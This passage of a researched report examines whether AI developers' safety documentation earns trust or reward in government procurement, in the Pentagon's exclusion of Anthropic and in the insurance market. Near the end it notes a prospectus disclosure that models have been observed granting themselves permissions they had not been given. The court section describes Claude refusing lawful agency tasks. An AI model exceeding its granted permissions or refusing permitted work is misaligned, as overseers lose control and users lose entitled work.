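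Many vendors treated the form as advertising. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its sheet, which made sense because the registry works as a catalogue and the sheet may be the first thing a customer sees. Another told governments that its product could "revolutionize government operations". Asked about performance, one vendor wrote that its system cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent, which is useful to a buyer but doesn't show whether the reports were right.

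Vendors also worried about who else would read their answers. Anyone can request documents from a public agency, and one vendor feared that whatever it wrote "could get right into your competitor's hands". Another said that it wouldn't disclose its methods because "that's our edge". A rough calculation shows how strongly these fears can weigh. A detailed answer pays off only if

Δp × V > C + q × L

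where Δp is the rise in the vendor's chance of winning a contract, V is the profit from the contract, C is the cost of writing the answer, q is the chance that a rival learns something useful from it, and L is the loss if one does. Suppose that the contract is worth $50,000 in profit, the extra detail costs $2,000 to write, and there is a one-in-ten chance of losing $80,000 to a rival. The right-hand side is then $10,000, so the extra detail would have to raise the chance of winning by 20 percentage points. If the buyer checks only that every box contains something, it raises it by nothing.

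Some gaps arose because many vendors build their products on a model such as GPT-4 and don't know what data its developer used. One suggestion in the interviews was to add standard entries for the most common models to the form, since "everyone is using GPT". A laboratory's system card could supply much of such an entry, and a vendor bidding for government work might prefer a model whose documents it can copy from. Kuehnert and colleagues didn't ask whether any vendor had chosen a model for this reason.

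One vendor did tell the researchers that, with state and local governments, vendors who share more get better opportunities. This is the closest thing in the study to evidence of a reward, but it is one interviewee's opinion. That interviewee appears to run a one-person company selling an AI governance platform, which would give them more reason than most to believe in disclosure. The same interviewee also raised the fear that documents would reach competitors.

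Evidence from agencies offers some support. A large city's privacy official described a vendor that answered the form frankly because it "felt safe in the relationship with us" and knew the questions weren't a trap. Its answers weren't perfect, but they gave the two sides something to work on together. Kuehnert and colleagues concluded that the form is most useful for starting a conversation. Candour could help a vendor at that stage if it persuades an official to keep talking, but that benefit would not appear in tender scores.

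The researchers didn't track which vendors won contracts, so the study can't show whether fuller sheets sold more. They interviewed people already involved in the coalition, recruited partly through personal connections, who probably care more about disclosure than the average vendor or official. That makes the thin answers more striking. The vendors they interviewed all had 200 employees or fewer. A large laboratory has lawyers to protect its trade secrets and publishes much of this information anyway, so it would lose less by giving full answers.

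The coalition could make the sheet a scored criterion. Kuehnert and colleagues asked interviewees about a system of badges, in which a better sheet would earn a higher badge and benefits such as a more prominent place in the registry or faster contracting. They advise the coalition not to base any quality certificate on the sheets alone, because vendors write them to sell their products. Independent audits or trial runs could check the vendors' claims. Without such checks, a vendor could earn a badge by describing a weak product well.

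### Licences for a dollar or less

In 2025, GSA negotiated cut-price access to the leading commercial AI models for federal agencies. Laura Stanton, a senior GSA official, said that agencies could get an enterprise licence for a dollar or less, according to Federal News Network. By December, 43 agencies had signed up. She said the deals appealed to agencies because they could try technology that would previously have been too expensive, or that they could have tested with only a few users.

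Documentation can't have earned a premium at these prices, since a supplier would have received only $43 if all 43 agencies had each paid it a dollar. The laboratories stood to gain a foothold, because staff would be used to their product by the time the introductory price ended. Thin documentation didn't keep a supplier out either. In September 2025, GSA announced an agreement with xAI at 42 cents per agency, about a month after the company had published its late model card for Grok 4.

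Agencies made these choices before M-26-04 existed. Vought told them to add the new requirements to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. Many agencies will therefore request a system card after their staff have used the model for months. An official who finds that the card lacks detail would then have to weigh that against the trouble of moving everyone to another product.

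Anthropic also had such an agreement. GSA terminated it in early 2026 amid a dispute between the company and the Department of War over limits on the military's use of Claude, even though Anthropic's system cards were among the most detailed on offer.

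## What does the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic show?

The Department of War, as the US defence department now calls itself, excluded Anthropic because the company refused to lift two limits on military use of Claude. Although the dispute was not about safety documentation, it bears on the argument that openness earns trust, because the government cited things Anthropic had said openly as reasons not to trust it. The exclusion also unsettled customers that had little to do with the military.

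### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin relied mostly on facts neither side contested. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's version, Claude Gov, had a looser usage policy than the commercial one. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement.

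In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. He said the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The restrictions therefore rested on much the same kind of knowledge that a system card records.

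In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. He met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

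Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI had a deal with the department (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sues the Pentagon after being labeled a threat to national security*). OpenAI seemed to accept the department's terms, but it said other safeguards would in practice impose the same limits Anthropic had wanted. It later conceded that its announcement looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said it was renegotiating some terms.

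Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3, under two laws. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic and written the department's risk assessment, e-mailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued on March 9, in San Francisco over one law and in Washington over the other. In San Francisco, Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled against them on August 27. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on April 8 to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in the military's choice of AI suppliers during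 a war. On September 25 they ruled two to one for the department.

| | San Francisco, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
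| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The Washington majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's finding that Anthropic meant no harm, but held that Anthropic's intent doesn't matter under the second law. The two courts do disagree about why the government acted.

The department mainly feared that Claude would refuse a lawful task during an operation and that people would die as a result. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the majority found sufficient evidence in Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a potential operation would break its terms of use. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), from a conservative site, adds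 that the record describes refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence.

A commander has good reason to avoid a tool that might refuse an order, even if its maker's reasons are honourable. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government before the Washington panel ruled. The institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* quotes its lawyer, Joel Thayer, saying that a company can't embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

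The evidence looked weaker to Lin in San Francisco. The refusals apparently occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. On the operation, she found only that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor questioning the use of Claude. The record contained no explanation of the executive's concern, and Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that press accounts in the record identify the operation as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader.

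Michael's risk assessment had also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during combat. Anthropic gave evidence that it couldn't see, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The government didn't contest this, but argued that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged model in future.

Anthropic claimed that the government was violating the First Amendment by retaliating against it for speaking out. Lin agreed, largely because of the timing. The two bans had been in place for two years while officials praised the product, and the record doesn't mention a supply-chain risk until after the dispute reached the newspapers. Michael complained in his memo that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". A threat to compel Anthropic's services and an e-mail about a nearly finished deal were also hard to reconcile with a belief that the company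 was a saboteur. Lin objected to the much broader punishment but did not tell the department to buy Claude, since it could always have chosen another supplier.

The Washington majority accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the government had acted against it, but found no link between the two. In the majority's view, the department would not do business with a supplier that rejected a term the department considered essential. The sequence of events fits both that explanation and retaliation for speech, since Anthropic refused the term and made its public statement on the same day.

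Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a Republican appointee, dissented. She thought that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress meant, and that the second law, like the first, requires malice. On her reading, a supplier would not become a supply-chain risk by announcing a restriction openly and in good faith. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing she had called Hegseth's decision "spectacular" overreach, while her colleagues focused on how unpredictable AI models are.

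The department can now keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Steptoe notes that the department has still not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly.

### Was candour used as evidence?

The majority relied partly on Anthropic's description of its product. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, which carries an Associated Press report, quotes the opinion as noting that Anthropic, by its "own admission", "encodes restrictions into Claude" to stop it from doing certain tasks. According to RedState, Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that designing a model to refuse certain uses counts as manipulating it, so manipulation was a "certainty" rather than just a risk. He also wrote that the court had no reason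 to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

Anthropic's candour made the government's case easier to prove but probably didn't decide it. Anthropic could not have hidden the two bans, because they were terms of a contract that the department had to read. Officials had also seen Claude refuse requests. Without the admission, the government would still have had the contract, the refusals and the failed negotiation as evidence.

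The admission may not have come from safety documentation at all. Katsas could have taken it from a court filing, since Anthropic's executives gave sworn descriptions of the company's safeguards to Lin. They described three layers in the commercial product:

- training that makes Claude follow human values more reliably
- software that detects harmful activity and sometimes intervenes
- a usage policy that customers agree to

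In Claude Gov, the software can only record risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. The ban on surveillance and autonomous weapons is "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic cannot enforce technically. This seems to conflict with the majority's claim about restrictions encoded in the model, but both could be right, because a model can learn in training to refuse some requests while only a contract forbids others.

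If training a model to refuse is a form of manipulation, the reasoning could apply to every major developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests and usually say so in their system cards. Describing those refusals in detail would give an official more to quote, but a laboratory that described them briefly would still be training its model the same way. Lin made a similar point about the San Francisco designation. The government had conceded there that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and only a lack of "trust" set Anthropic apart.

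Amodei's public writing mattered more in the San Francisco case than any technical document. In January 2026 he published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Going by Lin's page references, the essay and the interview fill 137 of the first 255 pages of the record that the government compiled to justify its decision. Michael's memo cited Amodei's public statements as a reason for distrust. Lin treated the same passages as direct evidence that the government was punishing speech.

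A brief filed in November is the closest example of someone using a developer's safety warnings against it. Foretek (2026), writing for the legal news service Law360, reports that a think tank aligned with Trump urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case and cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world. The catastrophic-risk chapters of system cards and risk reports contain many such statements. However, the brief came from an outside group, and a court may ignore it.

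The exclusion is a problem for the idea that safety documents earn trust. The department could learn a lot about how Claude behaves without consulting a system card, because it and its cloud providers tested every new Claude model before deployment. The tests used prompts that imitated real tasks, and Anthropic neither ran nor supervised them. The department said it couldn't trust the company, particularly what Anthropic might do to a future model, and a system card for an existing model can't show that.

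### The effect on customers

Three Anthropic executives described the damage in sworn statements in March, according to The Standard's summary of a Reuters report. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, estimated that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", including hundreds of millions from work for the department alone. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs the public-sector business, expected the company to lose more than $150 million a year in existing and anticipated defence contracts almost immediately. He had forecast more than $500 million a year in revenue from the whole public sector, and said that this could "shrink substantially or disappear altogether" if defence contractors left.

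Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, said more than 100 business customers had contacted the company to express "deep fear, confusion and doubt" about being associated with it. He also gave examples of deals that had been affected.

| Customer | What happened | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| A partner working for the Food and Drug Administration | Switched to a rival's model | More than $100 million in expected revenue |
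| Several financial institutions | Negotiations disrupted | About $180 million |
| An unnamed customer | Contract paused | $15 million |
| A financial technology company | Contract cut from $10 million to $5 million | $5 million |

If the deals don't overlap, they total about $300 million, or 15% of $2 billion, the lowest figure "multiple billions" could mean. Most of that $300 million was money Anthropic hoped to earn, not money it had lost. The rest of Rao's estimate is a projection of what would happen if many customers took Hegseth's announcement literally and cut all ties. Metz (2026), in *Anthropic tells judge it could lose billions If US shuns AI tool*, reports that Anthropic's lawyer gave the judge a wider range, from hundreds of millions of dollars to billions.

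Anthropic's executives had legal reasons not to lie in their sworn statements, but they made those statements to support a request for an emergency order, which Anthropic could win only by showing serious harm. Also, a customer who calls with worries has not necessarily cancelled. In April, the D.C. Circuit said the extent of the harm was "not fully clear", according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

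Safety had little to do with the deals that did falter. The financial technology company blamed the "situation" with the Pentagon, and contractors feared losing their own government work. These customers were avoiding a supplier that the government had attacked, whatever they thought of its models or documents. Anthropic had risked an agreement worth up to $200 million to keep its two restrictions, and Rao estimated that it could lose ten or more times that amount.

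Anthropic's business nevertheless kept growing, and the company overtook OpenAI among Ramp's customers a month after the designation. In court, the government cited April and June reports of Anthropic's revenue growth, along with a rise in its valuation, to argue that the label had done no real damage.

Lin gave the argument little weight because the growth came after her March 26 order, which had suspended most of the measures. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* cites reports that the administration was complying and letting government employees and contractors keep using Claude. The later revenue therefore isn't evidence of what a full ban would have cost. It does show that the publicity alone didn't drive away large numbers of customers, who could read the President's insults whether or not the ban was in force.

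The dispute may even have attracted some customers who admired Anthropic's stand. Nobody has separated that effect from the other reasons customers chose Claude, above all its strength in writing software. Customers drawn by the dispute would be rewarding a usage restriction and the publicity it brought, not a system card.

Parts of the government also still wanted Anthropic's product. In April, while the Washington designation was in force, Anthropic briefed officials on its new Mythos model. Lin cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, began to deploy it. Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. The model's capabilities seem to have mattered more to these buyers than the official view that its maker was a danger.

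### The limits of a single case

OpenAI is the closest comparison. It also documents its models' risks, and it won a deal the day Anthropic lost its own, so such documentation did not by itself deter the department. But the companies differed in more than their contract terms. Amodei had publicly criticised the administration's position, and in an internal memo that later leaked, he blamed Anthropic's treatment on its support for AI regulation and its failure to back Trump. This one comparison can't show how much of the exclusion was due to Anthropic's contract restrictions and how much to politics.

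The case also can't show that detailed documents are worthless to a military buyer. Anthropic won its clearance and its $200 million agreement while it was publishing long system cards, and its documentation could have helped. The court record doesn't show whether it did, or by how much. The case doesn't show that restrictions always drive away military customers either, because the department had accepted the same two bans until autumn 2025. A different administration, or the same one in peacetime, might have accepted them for longer.

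The exclusion may still affect what other developers publish. In San Francisco, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would chill debate about the risks of the technology. If they are right, some developers will write less about the tasks their models refuse. This is only a prediction so far, and testing it would require comparing what developers published before and after February 2026.

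The law is unsettled. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on November 18 that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the full court adopts Henderson's reading, a developer could again tell the Pentagon openly what its model will refuse to do without giving the Pentagon grounds for this kind of exclusion.

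## Do insurers charge less for well-documented AI?

There is no public evidence yet that insurers charge less for well-documented AI. They have a better reason than most customers to read about a model's failures, because they pay for some of the consequences. If detailed safety documentation helped them predict claims, competition should lower premiums somewhat for well-documented models. But most policies take no account of the model, many insurers are preparing to exclude generative AI however well its developer documents it, and the few that specialise in AI mainly want test results for the finished product.

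### How an insurer builds a premium

Liability insurance pays when a policyholder harms someone and owes them money. An insurer usually starts by charging a base rate per $1,000 of the customer's annual revenue, because a company with more sales has more people who could sue it. The insurer then multiplies that charge by factors for the customer's sector, the amount of cover, the deductible (the part of each loss the customer pays) and past claims. Finally, the underwriter who judges the application may add or subtract a percentage for qualities the other factors miss, such as how well the company is managed. In the ordinary US market, insurers file their rating plans with state regulators, and many states cap this last adjustment, commonly at 25% in either direction.

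Suppose a software company with $50 million in revenue wants $5 million of technology errors and omissions insurance, which pays when a product or service fails a client. The figures below are invented, but the order of the steps is typical.

| Step | Calculation | Premium so far |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of $2 per $1,000 of revenue | 50,000 × $2 | $100,000 |
| Sector: software for banks | × 1.2 | $120,000 |
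| Amount of cover and deductible | × 1.25 | $150,000 |
| No claims in five years | × 0.8 | $120,000 |
| Credit for using well-documented AI | × 0.95 | $114,000 |

The documentation credit saves the company $6,000 a year. An insurer could justify a credit of that size with a simple rule:

credit = a × r

where a is the share of the company's expected claims that come from AI, and r is the fraction of those claims that the better-documented model would avoid. If AI causes a tenth of the claims and the better model halves them, the credit is 5%. A credit of 20% would need AI to cause 40% of all claims. The rule also assumes that the better-documented model really is safer, or that its documentation warns the company about a weakness in time.

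The saving goes to the software company, not to the laboratory that wrote the system card. The laboratory gains only if the company chooses its model because of the $6,000. Marshall found that most model replacements need weeks of engineering, which would cost a company that already has a model more than $6,000. For a new customer with a model bill of $500,000 a year, the saving is equivalent to a price cut of about 1%.

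A laboratory that buys its own insurance would keep the whole credit, but its potential losses are far larger than other customers', and far fewer insurers are willing to cover them.

### Cover for firms that use AI

The software company probably already has some cover for AI without having answered any questions about it. Insurers call this silent cover, where a policy neither includes nor excludes AI by name. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks are covered this way, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. Trout (2025) adds in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that brokers expect existing policies to respond to most of the AI failures that have happened so far, and that courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour. An underwriter who sets the price from revenue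 and sector doesn't use a system card, and a customer who pays nothing extra for AI cover has no AI premium to discount.

Insurers are now trying to end silent cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes their scope. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (a category that includes defamation) when generative AI is the cause. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third removes cover for injury and damage from the policyholder's products or finished work.

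None of the three distinguishes between careful and careless developers. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes Verisk's definition of generative AI, which includes any machine-learning model that is trained on data and can create content. A company that builds on the best-documented model available would lose cover, as would a company that uses a model downloaded from an anonymous source.

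Nobody knows how widely insurers will use these exclusions. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026. The number of insurers is much smaller, since one that filed two forms in each state would account for 98 filings. Filing an exclusion also only gives an insurer the option to use it. American International Group told the Journal that it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically, and a Verisk executive who helped write the exclusions said in July that he didn't know how many insurers were using them.

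The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of insurance, including directors' and officers' insurance, which protects executives from personal liability. The exclusion removes cover for claims over the use or development of AI and over the policyholder's own AI policies and procedures. Even a company with careful written procedures would therefore lose cover for disputes about them.

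Brokers are resisting AI exclusions. Marsh, the largest, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and said it would advise clients to go elsewhere. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for AI risk. Documentation is more likely to affect the price if they do, because an insurer that charges separately for AI has to assess the risk.

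A few insurers already sell cover for AI failures. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, and its subsidiary HSB also offers AI cover. Armilla, a Canadian company that works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 that pays when an AI tool performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment, for example if a chatbot's accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. Cowbell will start selling a separate AI policy to smaller American firms on January 1, 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. That policy will cover AI agents that exceed their authority, act without a required approval or expose data.

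Specialist insurers often run simulations to estimate how frequently a system makes mistakes, which the Journal calls a de facto audit. A system card can't replace these simulations because it doesn't cover the customer's own system. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* reports that Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, recommends that underwriters examine model testing, human oversight and governance. A developer's test results could still be part of what underwriters examine.

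Documentation could also help a customer meet the terms of these policies. Some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, so a precise description of the model and its intended uses would reduce the risk of a dispute. This benefit may end during the policy year if the developer replaces the model. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Even 200 pages of documentation on a large language model would not avoid such an exclusion, since Anthropic concedes that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior".

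### AIUC-1 and the ElevenLabs policy

The clearest link between evidence of safety and insurance comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that arranges cover for AI agents and wrote the standard they have to meet. Its co-founder Rune Kvist, formerly of Anthropic, told Fortune (2025) that AI systems that pass the audit could get better terms, just as drivers get a better rate for airbags and anti-lock brakes. He made this prediction before the first policy was issued.

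The standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements and 130 controls, according to Plushcap's *What is AIUC-1 certification?*, a summary of a guide by the voice AI company ElevenLabs. They cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and risks to society. Some concern the organisation, including its legal policies and operating procedures, much as a SOC 2 report does. Unlike SOC 2 auditors, AIUC-1 auditors also attack the product, running simulations modelled on real AI failures, including hallucinations and prompt injection.

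ElevenLabs was the first to get insurance on this basis. It announced in February that its voice agents, which companies use for customer support and sales, had gone through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. ElevenLabs says the tests produced the "empirical risk profiles" that insurers need, and that customers can now insure an agent's actions "just like any other employee".

That is a lot of tests for a corporate security review, but few for an insurer. Even if the agents passed every one, their failure rate could plausibly be as high as one in 1,945, because the 95% upper limit after n independent tests with no failures is about 3/n. ElevenLabs has more than three million agents in use. If each handled ten conversations a day, that rate would mean about 15,000 failures daily. The rate in ordinary calls should be much lower, since the tests are designed to provoke failures, but the tests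 can't establish how much lower.

The ElevenLabs policy supports only part of the trust argument. ElevenLabs did gain access to insurance, but through an outside tester's certificate and tests rather than anything it published. The tests also cover the finished agent, so a laboratory whose language model runs inside one gets no separate credit for its system card. Whether the certificate lowers the price is unknown. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* attributes the policy to "leading insurers", and measuring any discount would require their quotes for the same agent with and without AIUC-1.

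Some companies do advertise a specific discount. Kovrr's *Receive Up to a 20% Discount on Your AI Insurance Premium* offers the discount to firms that use the company's software to track their AI systems and estimate possible losses. Kovrr names no insurer and cites no rate filing, so a buyer can't look up the discount in an insurer's approved plan. Even if Kovrr named the insurer, there might be no filing to check. Surplus lines insurers, which take on unusual risks and include much of the Lloyd's market, generally don't have to file their rates with American states.

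Kovrr's "up to" 20% would be true even if one customer got 20% and the rest got 2%. In the example above, a 20% credit would be worth $24,000 before subtracting the price of the software. In any case, the discount is for managing one's own use of AI. Kovrr describes current AI underwriting as "largely questionnaire-driven and subjective", which is reason to doubt that insurers have any settled discounts.

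### What frontier developers can buy

The big AI laboratories hold the same types of insurance as other technology companies, including errors and omissions, general liability and cyber policies, but the cover is small compared with the possible claims. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Another person put the figure significantly lower, but everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that it fell far short of what OpenAI needed (Insurance Journal, 2025). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, insurers had refused to provide comprehensive cover, and OpenAI was considering insuring itself with investors' money.

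Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't cover the full amount. OpenAI's $300 million in coverage would have paid a fifth of such a settlement, and Munich Re's largest AI policy would have paid a thirtieth.

In the prospectus it filed in October, Anthropic warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes a further warning that the company may be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. A company preparing to sell shares has a legal incentive to list every risk, and CBS News'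 *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that long lists are common. But George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, also described a shortage. He told the Journal that the largest developers are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover and that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

Long system cards therefore haven't got either laboratory the insurance cover it wants. They may have helped each laboratory get somewhat more cover than a secretive rival would have, but nobody outside the insurers can check. Anthropic's premiums for directors' and officers' cover are also rising, according to Sellers, but a company about to go public at a valuation of around a trillion dollars would expect higher premiums whatever it published.

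Even a generous discount would be small for a company of this size. Trout assumes that American property and casualty insurers charge on average 2% to 3% of the amount they cover. At 3%, OpenAI's $300 million of cover would cost $9 million a year, and a 20% discount would save $1.8 million. AI is probably more expensive to insure than the average risk. At 10%, the premium would be $30 million and the saving $6 million. Extra cover would be worth much more to a laboratory than a lower price, but insurers limit how much they will lose on any one customer based on their capital, which better documentation doesn't increase.

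Insurance may help AI laboratories demonstrate safety more than evidence of safety helps them buy insurance. The Journal reports that insurers sell them specialist policies partly to reassure nervous regulators and investors, because even a small policy shows that an outsider has assessed the risk and agreed to cover some of it.

### Do published risks help or hurt an application?

Underwriters have started asking AI companies for model cards and evaluation results, according to the interviewer in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026). An insurer that understands a risk can add less to the premium for uncertainty. After a loss, however, the insurer can search the same documents for a reason not to pay.

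If an insurance application becomes part of the policy, an inaccurate answer in it may count as a broken promise, which the insurer can use to refuse a claim. In an interview, David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders against insurers, advised companies to negotiate terms under which only knowing and important misstatements count and a mistake never cancels the whole policy. He also noted that a risk manager can more easily vouch for which internal policies a company has than for whether everyone follows them.

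In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the cyber insurance policy of International Control Services, an Illinois electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, but Travelers said the company used it only to protect its firewall. The two sides soon agreed to cancel the policy. The manufacturer lost its cover because it had described its security inaccurately, so a longer application would have helped only if it had been correct.

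A frank answer can therefore be worth having even if it raises the premium. Suppose the software company discloses that its AI assistant sometimes reveals confidential data, and the insurer charges 10% more, or $12,000. Suppose also that the company has a 2% chance each year of a $5 million claim, and that its frankness cuts the chance of the insurer refusing to pay from 30% to 5%. The gain in expected payments is

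0.02 × (0.30 − 0.05) × $5,000,000 = $25,000

which is about twice the extra premium. The reward for candour here is more reliable cover, and it wouldn't appear in any comparison of prices.

Published findings can put a developer's cover at risk by showing what it already knew. Liability policies often exclude claims that arise from circumstances the policyholder knew about before the cover began. Anthropic's prospectus discloses that models have been observed "granting themselves permissions they had not been given", as Bloomberg Law notes. If a model later did so on a customer's network, an insurer could argue that Anthropic already knew about the problem. Anthropic could answer that it had known of a general tendency, not of an incident likely to lead to a claim, and that the insurer could have read the same finding before selling the policy.

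The investor David Sacks, who sits on a White House task force on AI, sees a similar effect as an advantage. According to the Journal, he suggested that insurers could in some circumstances deny directors' cover because of a safety issue that staff had reported internally under the industry's voluntary agreement on controls. Sacks meant that this would help enforce the agreement, but it might also make executives prefer that staff not write such reports.

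Published findings may help more than they hurt when a developer seeks directors' cover. McMullin says many AI lawsuits concern what a company told its shareholders about the technology. A developer that has published its worst test results is harder to accuse of hiding them, so an underwriter who expects such lawsuits has a reason to prefer that developer. None of these arguments has yet been tested in a reported dispute over an AI developer's system card, and whether publishing helps or hurts may depend on the wording of each policy.

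### The precedent of cyber insurance

National Law Review compares the AI insurance market to the early years of cyber insurance, when older policies unintentionally covered hacking, insurers added exclusions, and a separate market developed to cover it explicitly. Cyber insurance has now existed long enough to provide evidence of how insurers use information about a customer's security.

For *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), Sasha Romanosky, Lillian Ablon, Andreas Kuehn and Therese Jones read the exclusions, security questionnaires and premium formulas in policies that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Some insurers charged a flat rate. Others based the premium on the customer's revenue or assets, adjusted for its industry and the amount of cover. Only the more sophisticated formulas also adjusted for particular security measures. The questionnaires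 focused on the type and quantity of data a company held, with rather little on its technical systems.

So a company with excellent security could pay the same premium as a careless one of the same size, depending on its insurer. This was partly because insurers lacked data on which measures prevented claims. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared its customers' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Companies that used automated tools to enforce secure settings on their computers were about six times less likely to have a cyber incident than those that didn't. Multi-factor authentication, which insurers had been demanding for several years, made an incident only 1.4 times less likely, and only if the company used it everywhere that mattered.

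Insurers had thus required authentication before they knew how it compared with other measures. After ransomware losses rose around 2020, they tended to make it a condition of getting cover at all. An AI insurer might do the same with a short list of safeguards, such as human approval before an agent moves money.

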